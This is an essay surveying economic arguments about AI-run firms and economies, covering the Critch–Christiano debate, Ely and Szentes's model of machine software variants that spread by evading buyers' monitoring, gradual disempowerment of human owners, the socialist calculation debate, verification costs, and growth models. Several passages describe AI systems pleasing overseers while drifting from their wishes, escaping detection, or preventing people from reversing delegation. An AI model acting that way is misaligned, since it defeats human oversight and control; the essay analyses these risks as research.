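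Critch answered that loyalty is a matter of degree, and that competition would reduce it. He imagined an AI chief executive that meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The board finds that these meetings make the company slower than its rivals and tells the AI to manage without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never agree to stop together. Critch saw this as a failure of bargaining between companies, since each AI had followed its instructions.

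Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of the misalignment developers are already trying to prevent. He also thought it odd to describe the companies as maximising profit if their shareholders never received any. Another reader asked why the AI chief executives, who can foresee the problem, wouldn't propose the agreement themselves.

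The two also disagreed about how much it would cost a company to look after people. Christiano thought it would cost very little. He estimated that if the average investor saved 99 per cent of their income, someone who saved 95 per cent would see their share of the world's wealth fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income saved, the fall is closer to a third, which makes his case slightly stronger.

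The result is very different at people's current savings rate, which Christiano put at about 25 per cent worldwide. Suppose that people and AI-run firms each start with half of all wealth and earn the same return, but people reinvest 25 per cent of it and the firms reinvest everything. When the firms' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, people's wealth has grown only tenfold, and their share is 0.1 per cent. This decline is only relative, but anyone who rents a home has to compete with bidders whose wealth has grown a thousand times as much as theirs. Christiano would presumably answer that people whose needs stayed the same could save more of their income as they got richer, which is true of people who start with enough investments to live on.

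Critch replied that people who wanted to keep their influence would find it easiest to copy the companies that pursued only growth, or to invest in them. Even people who disliked those companies would then help fund their spread. Christiano asked why those companies would be better at growing, and Critch never gave an example that satisfied him.

Carl Shulman, another participant, doubted that governments would let things go so far. He argued that the United States, China and a few allies control most of the world's output and could slow down. They have also avoided nuclear war, and loyal AI advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch still saw a 10 per cent or greater chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out this century, compared with about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single AI or group.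 Both figures are personal estimates, not based on a model.

Christiano's argument is more convincing if loyal AI is almost as cheap and fast as other AI, because companies would then have little reason to accept less loyal AI. Critch's scenario is more plausible if loyalty requires constant human checking, because a board that needs a week to review what its rivals decide in an hour would face the pressure he describes.

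However, Christiano doesn't think control is safe. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared a heavily automated economy to one where people had delegated their work to 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees, who would be far more powerful, could stop them from reversing the change. He and Critch disagree mostly about whether the trouble would start with disloyal AI or with competition between companies whose AI was fairly loyal.

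### Machines that make too many machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) gives a more precise account of how companies could stop serving people even when people own everything. In the model, consumers own all the firms and all the electricity. Each firm runs one machine, whose software determines how its output is divided between new machines and goods for people. The firm chooses only how much electricity to supply. A machine lasts for one round and installs its own software on every machine it makes.

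An ideal machine makes exactly one copy of itself and uses the rest of its capacity for people. Suppose it can make 1.5 units in a round, so it makes one new machine and 0.5 units of goods. A small software error then produces a variant that makes 1.01 machines and 0.49 units of goods. The variant is slightly worse for people, but its numbers grow by 1 per cent a round.

If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, nobody pays for the variant's copies, so a firm that owns one gives it less electricity and it dies out. If buyers can't see the software at all, the variant gets the same price and the same electricity as any other machine, and it takes over. Still greedier variants can then replace it. The only stable outcome is that machines make only more machines. People still own the electricity, but its price is zero because it can only be used to make machines that nobody will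 pay for.

The most interesting case is the one in between, where buyers see how many copies a machine made but with some error. Ely and Szentes assume the worst for the variants, which is that buyers scrap all the offspring of any machine they catch. A variant's growth is then

growth per round = copies made × chance of escaping notice

Suppose the error follows a triangular distribution from -0.1 to 0.1, so that errors near either limit are rare. Buyers then have a 12.5 per cent chance of catching a variant that makes 1.05 copies, so its numbers shrink by about 8 per cent a round. They have only a 0.5 per cent chance of catching one that makes 1.01 copies, so its numbers grow by about 0.5 per cent a round. Ely and Szentes prove that however small the errors are, some variant is subtle enough to spread, so human consumption eventually falls to zero.

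In the example, a variant that began as one machine in a million would take about 2,800 rounds to catch up with the normal machines. If monitoring were ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing variant would take about 280,000 rounds. If each round lasted a year, people would have plenty of time to notice that they were getting fewer goods.

The proof also requires that large errors become steadily rarer up to the limit. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5 per cent chance of catching the variant that makes 1.01 copies. Its numbers would then shrink by 4 per cent a round, so the subtle variants would lose as well.

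A more practical weakness is the model's assumption that machines pass on their own software and nobody replaces it. A company could stop the errors from accumulating by installing a clean, approved copy on every new machine. The assumption is not absurd, since Ely and Szentes mention that companies already use AI to help train new AI. The model is best read as a warning against letting AI systems design their successors without independent checks. It doesn't show that markets would inevitably stop serving people.

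### Keeping the shares and losing control

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of what they own even if the software had no errors and the machines followed instructions. They think firms and governments have served people reasonably well partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, firms and governments could have less reason to respect the laws that protect people, even if those laws stayed the same.

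Suppose a woman owns 1 per cent of an AI-run company that earns 100 a year. Her share of the profit is 1, but she can spend it only if the company pays a dividend. If the AI managers recommend reinvesting everything, she has to decide whether they are right about a business she can't understand. Most other shareholders will be relying on AI advice too. She can sell her shares, but only for what a buyer expects to get out of them. If the company breaks the law, she depends on courts and officials who may also be relying on AI. She could remain a legal owner throughout and have very little influence.

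Kulveit and colleagues think that losing influence in one area would cause people to lose it in others. Companies that no longer needed human workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suited them. A government funded by taxes from those companies would have less reason to listen to voters, much as governments with large oil revenues depend less on their citizens' taxes.

Korinek noticed a modest version of this in existing technology companies, which accumulate wealth while their shareholders have very limited rights of control. But those shareholders have still done well. Investors have long known much less than managers, and dividends, takeovers and the threat of lawsuits have kept most companies acting roughly in investors' interests. Kulveit and colleagues describe ways these safeguards could fail, but they don't estimate how quickly that would happen or how much automation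 it would take.

Critics replied online that people with loyal and wise AI advisers could ask them whether humans were losing control and what to do about it. A defender of the paper questioned who would ask, and imagined an adviser that confirms the danger and recommends a massive reform of government. The adviser then says it can't help with the reform, because destabilising a government is illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

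An adviser that obeys the law could still help people to vote, sue, organise or draft a bill, so the defender's example doesn't show that advice would be useless. But those methods work only while officials respond to them. The critics' reply is therefore strongest for the early years of an AI-run economy, when governments would still need human taxpayers and soldiers, and weaker once governments no longer needed them.

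## The view that no AI could manage a whole economy

Most of the arguments so far depend on the assumption that AI systems could manage production at least as well as people. Some economists doubt that anyone could manage a whole economy, with or without AI. Their case goes back to a dispute of the 1920s and 1930s over whether a socialist government could plan production. A newer argument is that even if AI could do nearly all the work, people would still have to check it.

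### Why a planner needs prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked how a government that owned every factory would decide whether to build a railway. It could let people buy consumer goods with money and see what they wanted. But nobody in such an economy buys or sells steel mills, machines or coal mines, so they have no prices, and the government can't add up what the railway would cost.

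Suppose a railway route over the hills needs 1,000 tonnes of steel and 50,000 hours of labour, while a tunnel needs 600 tonnes and 70,000 hours. The tunnel saves 400 tonnes of steel but takes 20,000 more hours, so it is the better choice only if a tonne of steel is worth more than 50 hours of labour. Engineers can't work out whether it is, because that depends on what every factory could do with the same steel and workers. In a market economy, those factories bid for both, and the railway company can compare their prices.

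Some socialists proposed to count everything in hours of labour instead. Mises answered with an example of two goods that each take ten hours of labour in total, although one uses twice as much of a scarce raw material. Counting hours would give both goods the same value, so it would not account for the material's scarcity.

He allowed some exceptions. An economy in which nothing changed could keep using the prices it had inherited. A state-owned firm surrounded by private firms could use their prices in its calculations. A giant AI-run firm could likewise plan internally as long as it traded with other firms. But if it took over its suppliers, and then their suppliers, it would have fewer and fewer prices to plan with.

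### Finding prices by trial and error

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planner could find the right prices without private owners. In his scheme, a central board sets the prices of all inputs. Factory managers must produce as cheaply as possible and expand output until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price of anything that runs short and lowers the price of anything left over.

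Suppose that at a price of p, factories want 100 − 2p tonnes of steel and mills supply 3p. If the board starts at 10, factories want 80 tonnes and get 30. If it adds 1 to the price for every 10 tonnes of shortage, the price rises to 15, then 17.5, and approaches 20, where factories want 60 tonnes and mills supply 60. The board only needs to know the size of the shortage, not either formula. But it does have to choose a suitable step size, because if it changed the price by 4 for every 10 tonnes of shortage or surplus, the price would alternate between 10 and 30 forever.

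In an essay published in 1967, Lange wrote that his answer to the critics would now be "so what's the trouble?" A computer could solve the equations in less than a second, he argued, and he called the market a computing device from before the electronic age. In his view, the market was slow and its mistakes cost people money, whereas a computer could go through the same trial and error without bankrupting anyone. He still saw a use for markets where no computer could solve the equations, and for confirming forecasts of what consumers would buy.

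However, the computer needs both formulas to calculate the price of 20, which the board did not. To supply them, somebody has to find out how much steel every factory would buy at every price. Replacing the market with a computer saves time, but it brings back the problem of gathering information.

### Knowledge that nobody can hand over

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that the real economic problem is gathering the information, since working out the best plan from complete information is only logic. A committee of experts can collect scientific knowledge, but much of what managers know concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship has room in its hold. Statistics lose this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. The planner therefore has to leave decisions that depend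 on it to what Hayek called the "man on the spot".

That man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, but not much. If a tin mine closes somewhere, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of firms use less of it without learning why.

Friedrich Hayek argued in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), that people discover which goods are wanted and who can make them most cheaply by competing, so a planner can't collect these facts beforehand. He compared competition to a race, which nobody would bother to hold if they already knew who would win. Many skills also consist of spotting an opportunity when it turns up, so the people who have them couldn't list them for a government agency.

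*On Hayek's confutation of market socialism* separates Hayek's objection from Mises's earlier one. Mises thought rational planning was logically impossible in an economy without money prices for the means of production. Hayek thought Lange's scheme, which did have prices, was impractical because of the data it would need. An AI planner could easily calculate some sort of price for everything, so Hayek's objection is the harder one for it to meet.

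### What more computing power would solve

Computing power does overcome the objection that a planner would have too many equations to solve. A 1990 foreword to Mises's essay repeats a Soviet economist's joke that even computers would take 30,000 years to draw up one complete annual plan. A computer a million times as fast would need eleven days. Defenders of planning have made this point, and *Against Hayek* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 2007) is one example, which also discusses when centralisation helps.

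But *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, a paper on how AI could help planners, takes the required output of each good as given, though Hayek considered deciding on that output the difficult part.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI could change who should control a business, because it records local knowledge that used to be tacit (known, but hard to put into words) and lets decision-makers process much more information. For example, a manager at a grocery chain may know from experience what sells before a holiday, and the chain used to lose that knowledge when she quit. If software has learned it from her orders, head office can use it in 500 shops and has less need to leave the ordering to her.

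The Cosmos Institute's essay *AI won't fix central planning* says that some knowledge can't be separated from the person who has it. Its example is a bank manager who understands a conversation through years of experience, shapes it with her own questions and stands to lose if she judges badly. The essay argues that more processing power can't supply any of this. That seems right about an unusual borrower. For ordinary loans, though, the bank mainly needs to predict who will repay, and software can learn to do that from past loans without understanding borrowers as she does.

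Getting honest information is harder than getting a lot of it. A factory manager who can make 100 tonnes has reason to report 80 if the board will base his target on his report. The introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay recounts Hayek's objection that Lange's board would need an army of controllers to catch managers who cheated. AI systems could do this work by monitoring every meter and camera. AI managers might also have no careers to protect and so no reason to lie, if their developers had given them the right goals.

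Households would still have a reason to exaggerate how much they want things. If a planner gave flats with a sea view to whoever wanted them most, people would claim to want one more than they did. People reveal how much they want something when they have to give up something else to get it. The planner could auction the flats, but then it would be running a market in consumer goods, which Lange's scheme already included.

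An auction also can't show whether people want something that doesn't exist yet. To find out, a planner would have to experiment, such as by selling ten new kinds of bread in ten towns. It would have to fund ideas that it predicted would do badly, and drop the ones that failed. Hayek's argument doesn't prove that an AI planner couldn't do this, and Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that neither Hayek nor Mises conclusively showed that planning is impossible in principle. But faster computers wouldn't make the experiments much shorter, since customers would still need a few weeks to find out whether they liked the bread.

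Peter Boettke, who co-wrote a history of the dispute, *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), is less willing to concede the principle. In *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, published by Human Progress, he and Tupy argue that prices come out of owners' bids for scarce resources, so they are not pre-existing facts that a computer could collect. When lithium becomes expensive, users conserve it and look for alternatives because their own money is at stake. A planner can calculate a shadow price for lithium, but somebody still needs a reason to act on it. In a fully automated economy, the planner might program its factories to respond. The incentive problem is therefore most serious while people still make many of the decisions.

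### AI systems as part of the economy

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks better AI could make planning harder because it would also make the economy more complex. In Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025), he points out that firms and individuals would use AI too, so an AI planner would have to predict what millions of other AI systems would do. He doesn't expect any one AI to be far enough ahead of the others to do this.

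Suppose a planner has 10,000 times as much compute as any one trader, and predicting a trader takes as much compute as the trader uses. The planner can then predict 10,000 traders, which is too few to help in a market of millions. If everyone's compute doubles, the planner can still predict only 10,000.

But a planner might not have to predict each trader separately. A supermarket can forecast bread sales quite well without knowing what any one customer will buy. Tabarrok's argument also assumes that many owners have roughly comparable AI. A government that controlled nearly all the chips could avoid the problem by not letting anyone else run powerful systems.

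The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the argument is reasonable if AI agents trade much as firms do now, but replies that they might choose not to. If everyone would gain from a more stable economy, the agents could agree to rules that limited competition and made their behavior more predictable. A strong enough alliance could then withstand agents that broke the rules. He notes that people might be bad at following such rules, and the alliance might then punish them too.

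Hadfield and Koh give some reason to think AI agents could be predictable. Developers build them to pursue an objective as well as they can with the information they have. Standard economic models describe people the same way, though often inaccurately. But competing agents have reasons to keep secrets. If every seller knows the most a buyer would pay, the buyer will end up paying it. Mowshowitz's reply shows that agents could make the economy easier to plan, but it is less clear that rival owners would let them.

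### Why this doesn't protect human managers

An economy without a planner could still consist entirely of AI-run firms. Tabarrok expects something close to this and calls it "an economy of von Neumanns," after the mathematician John von Neumann.

A market of AI-run firms would have the prices that Mises considered essential, provided the firms had separate owners who bought and sold machines and materials. It could also use the local knowledge that Hayek cared about if every firm had software on site. An AI system running a single bakery could notice that the oven was idle on Tuesday afternoons and rent it out. Like a human baker, it could use less butter when the price rose without knowing why it had risen.

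Hayek's argument implies that firms with more local knowledge have an advantage, and a human baker who has served the same street for twenty years may well know more about her customers than an AI-run competitor does. But each sale the competitor recorded would reduce her advantage. The debate about planning therefore gives us reason to doubt that a single AI could run everything, and perhaps that a giant firm could absorb all its suppliers, but little reason to think that human-run firms would survive in a market full of AI-run ones.

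### The cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers a better argument for keeping people in charge. It compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. More compute and data keep lowering the cost of doing the task, but the cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. This widens what the paper calls the measurability gap, the difference between what AI can do and what people can afford to check.

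The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples here are only illustrations.

| Zone | Cost of using AI | Can people afford to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Low | Yes | Answering a customer's question about opening hours |
| Runaway risk | Low | No | Writing a bank's ten-year lending strategy |
| Human artisan | High | Yes | Restoring an antique chair |
| Pure tacit | High | No | Calming a feud between two founders |

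Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first. A user can tell within seconds whether the result is any good.

Suppose a lawyer takes four hours to write a contract, so she writes ten in a 40-hour week. If AI drafts each one in a minute and she needs half an hour to check it, she can finish 80 a week. A system that drafts a hundred times faster wouldn't let her finish more, because checking already takes all her time. If a contract involves foreign law and takes four hours to check, AI saves her no time unless she stops checking.

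On this point, Catalini and colleagues disagree with Restrepo, who expects output to grow with compute once machines can do all the bottleneck work. They argue that verification would itself be the bottleneck, and that people would still have work verifying what AI does, deciding what it should aim for, and, as underwriters, accepting responsibility when it goes wrong.

### Why firms might skip the checks

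A firm may not find checking worthwhile even when the benefit to society exceeds the cost. Suppose checking a contract costs 300 and catches every error. Without checking, one contract in 50 contains an error that costs 25,000, so the average loss is 500 per contract. If clients and other outsiders bear four-fifths of the losses, the firm saves 300 by not checking and loses only 100. Competitors that check have higher costs and may lose customers to it. The law could correct this by making firms pay more than 60 per cent of the losses they cause.

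A firm might instead use AI to check the AI's work. If the drafting system makes 10 errors in 100 contracts, an independent checker that misses one error in ten will leave one. But a checker built on the same model may have the same blind spots. If it misses eight of the ten, clients receive eight bad contracts, all marked as checked. Catalini and colleagues consider this worse than it looks because it creates false confidence.

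They also expect good human checkers to become rarer. People learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts of it, and firms are giving those parts to AI. The paper cites Brynjolfsson and others, who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to others, mostly where AI replaced people's work rather than assisting them. This fits the argument, but it won't be clear for years whether it has caused a shortage of experts. Meanwhile, experts who record what they know to train AI are helping to replace themselves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the same process, and these experts are in the grocer's position.

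### Hollow and augmented economies

Catalini and colleagues call the bad outcome a "hollow economy", in which measured output grows explosively while people get less of what they want and lose control of what the machines are doing. Suppose an economy makes 100 units of output, people check all of them, and each unit uses up 0.3 units of resources, so the net benefit is 70. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, but people can still check only 100. If one in five of the 900 unchecked units is useful, useful output is 100 + 180 = 280, while production uses up 300. The net benefit has fallen to −20, but official statistics would show tenfold growth.

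In an "augmented economy", people's ability to check AI's work grows along with AI. If they could check all 1,000 units and ensure each was useful, the net benefit would be 700. To build such an economy, the paper suggests tools that condense an AI system's behaviour into something an expert can read, simulated practice to replace the experience people gained in lost junior jobs, and systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can supervise them. It also recommends public investment in verification, and liability rules like the one in the contract example.

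The hollow economy resembles Ely and Szentes's model, where buyers can't quite tell which machines are serving them. In both, firms compete on what customers can measure, and everything else gets worse. The argument from verification is therefore a reason to keep people in charge, but it also explains why competition might push them out anyway, so we can't use it to predict that they will stay.

An augmented economy would not need many human managers either. The paper predicts that firms will become a "sandwich", in which people set the goals, AI does the work and people check the results. In a16z crypto's *AI just gave you superpowers*, an interview about the paper, Catalini imagines one human director, or a small team, steering a swarm of agents. Such a firm would still be human-run only if the director made the main decisions instead of automatically approving the agents' decisions.

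### What would weaken the argument

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. A simple program can verify a formal mathematical proof that took years to find. Shareholders can also judge management by profit and loss. They don't have to examine every decision of an AI-run bakery if they can see that it makes money and its customers come back. This method is slow and misses harm to outsiders, but most shareholders already supervise human managers this way.

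Independent AI checkers would also help. In the contract example, both systems had the same blind spots. Companies could reduce this overlap by using models with different developers and training data, though models trained on much the same text may still share some errors.

A fair assessment of AI also compares its mistakes with people's. If human lawyers left a costly error in one contract in 25, an AI that left one in every 50 contracts would be an improvement, even if nobody checked its work. People might still prefer the lawyers if the AI's mistakes were far larger or if all its copies made the same mistake on the same day.

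Finally, human judgement may lose value faster than the argument assumes. Catalini expects people to keep an advantage where the future is too uncertain to assign probabilities, such as in financial markets during a geopolitical upheaval. But according to the paper, this area should shrink as AI gets better at simulating the world. In the interview with a16z crypto, he said that a good software engineer probably needed a lot less judgement than in December, only months earlier.

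## How much more productive an AI-run economy could be

Most of the arguments about displacement and separation depend on how much more productive AI-run firms would be. A human-run shop could survive if its costs were 10 per cent higher than its AI-run rival's, but probably not if they were ten times as high. How quickly the gap opens also matters, because governments and workers need time to adjust.

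### Why the growth rate matters

Suppose AI-run firms produce 1 of an economy's 100 units of output. Human-run firms produce the other 99, and their output grows by 2 per cent a year. If AI-run output grows by 20 per cent a year, it catches up after t years, where

1 × 1.20^t = 99 × 1.02^t

If AI-run firms start with 1 per cent of total output and grow by 20 per cent a year, while human-run firms grow by 2 per cent, AI-run output would match human-run output after ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.02), or about 28 years. If AI-run output grows by only 7 per cent a year, catching up would take about 96 years. After 50 years, AI-run firms would produce 97 per cent of total output in the fast case and 10 per cent in the slow one.

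Human-run firms keep growing in both cases, so they decline only relative to AI-run firms. When the AI-run firms catch up, human-run firms produce about 173 units in the fast case and about 660 in the slow one. But the calculation assumes that AI-run firms don't outbid human-run firms for land or staff. A small sector can also grow by 20 per cent a year just by drawing workers and capital from the rest of the economy, which it can't do once it is most of the economy.

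### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI helps people but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as the average person, do research on their own and multiply. Both economies start in 2025 with the same output, capital, population and technology.

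Tool World output = capital^0.35 × (technology × people)^0.65

Agent World output = capital^0.35 × (technology × (people + ω × agents))^0.65

Here ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do. If 100 agents join 100 people and ω is 1, the labour input doubles, and output rises by 57 per cent even without new buildings or ordinary machines. In Tool World, AI helps only by making researchers more productive, so technology improves faster. In both economies, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

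Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He labels several of them highly speculative or pure speculation.

| Parameter | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Share of output invested in compute | 0.3 to 10 per cent |
| Fall in the price of compute | 15 per cent a year, down to 1 per cent of its 2025 level |
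| Agents that one unit of compute can run | 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| People whose work one agent can do | 1 to 10 |
| Human researchers one agent can replace | 1 to 20 |
| Earliest year in which agents can multiply themselves | 2026 to 2030 |

Without AI, the model economy grows by 1.8 per cent a year. Tool World grows by 2.0 per cent on average and Agent World by 5.8 per cent. By 2045, Agent World's output is on average about three and a half times Tool World's.

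A few runs in which output explodes pull that average up, so it is a poor guide to the typical run. At the median growth rates of 2.0 and 4.6 per cent, Agent World is only about 1.65 times as large after 20 years. In 2 per cent of the runs, Agent World ends up slightly smaller, because it has too little compute and its agents are inefficient.

The two parameters that matter most are the number of agents a unit of compute can run and the share of output that goes into compute. Agent World grows only a little faster than Tool World when agents make up less than a quarter of its researchers. When they make up 90 per cent or more, it grows at least 15 percentage points a year faster by 2045, and one figure in the RAND study is twice that.

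Some of the gap follows from the definitions, because Agent World can build more workers while Tool World is limited to those its population supplies. Sytsma himself calls the direction of the result unsurprising.

He also assumes that the agents are safe and work reliably for human ends, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or political backlash. The model has no explicit limit on energy. Its results therefore describe the benefits of an Agent World in which nearly everything goes well. Sytsma calculated that Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for its lower output until 2045, depending on how much society dislikes risk. He considers this a fairly low threshold if the risks include human extinction. But he also estimates that getting agents that can multiply one year sooner is worth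 about 60 per cent of a year's output, which would be a strong incentive to hurry.

### Ten tasks and one bottleneck

Sytsma's agents can replace people in everything. Economists disagree most about what would happen if AI could replace people in almost everything. Much of their work builds on a 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, who treat AI as the latest stage of an automation that began with the Industrial Revolution. They started from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which more automation always brings faster growth. Growth in the United States was roughly steady throughout the twentieth century despite a lot of automation, so they added the assumption that tasks can't easily stand in for one another:

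output = [average of (amount of each task)^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, no amount of one task can fully make up for a shortage of another. When σ is one-half, output is the harmonic mean of the tasks, the same average that Imas and colleagues use for a firm's competence.

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, 100 workers, and a σ of one-half. Each worker can do one unit of any task, and each machine can do one unit of any automated task. Without machines, each task gets ten workers and output is 10. The table shows what happens when engineers automate nine of the tasks and when they automate all ten.

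| Machines | Output if only people can do the tenth task | Output if machines can do all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50 | 50 |
| 900 | 100 | 100 |
| 9,900 | 550 | 1,000 |
| 99,900 | 925 | 10,000 |

With 9,900 machines, each of the nine automated tasks gets 1,100 units, while the tenth gets 100 because there are only 100 workers. Ten times as many machines would raise output from 550 to 925, but no number of machines could raise it above 1,000.

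With 400 machines, the tenth task isn't a bottleneck. There are more than enough people to do it, so some of them work beside the machines, and every task gets 50 units. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that labour can stop being scarce like this whenever automation outpaces the supply of machines. In the example, people become the bottleneck only with more than 900 machines.

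The tenth task could also be a resource, such as land, in which case better AI would not remove the limit.

### How much infinite productivity would add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft, use the same production function to estimate the gain from making some of today's tasks infinitely productive. If s is the share of spending that goes to those tasks and nothing else changes,

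new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They set σ at 0.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67. This difference matters much more than its size suggests.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 per cent of spending) | +0.9% | +2% | +4% |
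| All cognitive work (one-third) | +19% | +50% | +125% |
| Everything but 5 per cent | 3.6 times | 20 times | 400 times |

The middle row probably understates the gain from automating cognitive work, because the formula leaves the displaced office workers idle. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, a third of output pays for cognitive work, a third for other human work and the rest for capital. If all the office workers moved into other human work and were equally productive there, they would double its labour supply. The production function would then give a gain of about 48 per cent, even with σ at 0.3. But retraining office workers as electricians or nurses would take a long time, so the middle row's lower figure may be closer for the first years.

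Estimates for AI research don't settle the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether more compute could make up for fewer researchers. One version of their model suggests that it could, but the other, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, suggests that companies need both.

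### When growth would speed up or slow down

Each gain in the table happens only once. Whether growth stays high depends on what happens to the tasks that people still do.

If people must do some tasks forever, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. If machines keep taking over the remaining tasks but never finish, the result depends on the pace. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income, although they do an ever smaller share of the tasks.

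If machines can do everything, output depends only on how many machines there are and how good they are, and machines can build more machines. An economy that invests 20 per cent of its output and loses 5 per cent of its machines a year, with machines worth two and a half years' output, adds 3 per cent to its stock of machines annually. If each machine becomes twice as productive, the stock grows by 11 per cent a year, and if productivity doubles again, by 27 per cent. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes this as the third economic age. Land was the scarce factor before the Industrial Revolution and labour has been since, but now nothing essential would be scarce. In Korinek and Suh's model, however, growth eventually stops and wages collapse if a factor such as minerals is in fixed supply.

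Automating research has a more extreme effect, because better technology then speeds up further research. Suppose technology starts out improving by 2 per cent a year, and that rate doubles whenever technology doubles. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next takes 12.5 and the one after that 6.25. If this pattern continues, all the doublings fit within 50 years, and output becomes infinite at the end of that time. No real economy could produce infinite output, but growth could become very fast before physical limits slowed it down.

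Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. They rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do increasingly demanding tasks. In the business-as-usual scenario, there is always a harder task left for people, and output and wages keep growing at about the pace of the past century. In two others, the human brain sets a limit on how hard tasks can be, and machines reach that limit after either 20 years or five. Output then grows about ten times as fast as in the first scenario, while wages collapse. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks, such as office work, but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, but recover once there are enough machines to make people scarce again.

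The growth rates in these scenarios come from assumptions about when full automation arrives. Korinek and Suh took their dates from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

### The highest and lowest estimates

The lowest estimates come from economists who add up the savings from tasks that AI can already do or soon will. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points over the next decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel estimating 0.7 points. After ten years, the economy would be about 1 per cent larger than without AI by Acemoglu's estimate, and 7 per cent larger by Aghion and Bunel's. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes Acemoglu's warning that lower costs don't always make people better off. For example, a bank that replaces its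 telephone staff with a chatbot saves money even if its customers get worse help.

These studies don't describe an economy run by AI, since they leave most work and nearly all management to people.

Jones and Tonetti look further ahead in two simulations based on American history. In the first, machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which improved 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. This second simulation starts with growth at 4.2 per cent, about twice the long-run American average, so the economy would first have to reach that rate.

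Whether growth explodes in their model depends roughly on whether this number is greater than 1:

(0.5 + x/(1 − σ))/3

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the annual improvement in people's own productivity, and 3 is the initial growth rate of total output. The historical x of 1.7 gives 0.98, and the computer industry's x of 4 gives 2.1. But if σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the historical pace alone would give 1.3. A different σ would change some of the other estimates too, so this is only a rough check. It still suggests that the reassuring simulation depends on a number that economists don't know very well. Jones and Tonetti also had to ask ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in the past, and they call this measurement "heroic".

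Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. It puts Charles Jones's fastest scenario at 13 per cent, somewhat higher than in the draft. It expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and bottlenecks might also matter less than Jones and Tonetti suppose. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues allows explosive growth even with bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

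Most of these differences come from disagreement about how soon machines could do the last few tasks and how much those tasks would limit output until then. Restrepo's result that output eventually grows in line with compute applies only after machines have removed every bottleneck, so it doesn't help predict when that will happen.

### What current measurements can show

Researchers have measured AI's effect on single tasks much better than its effect on whole economies. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports speed-ups of 14 to 56 per cent in controlled experiments, but describes the evidence on productivity as mixed. It also lists reasons why faster tasks may not lower a firm's costs, including the work of checking results, legal liability and the expense of fitting AI into existing systems.

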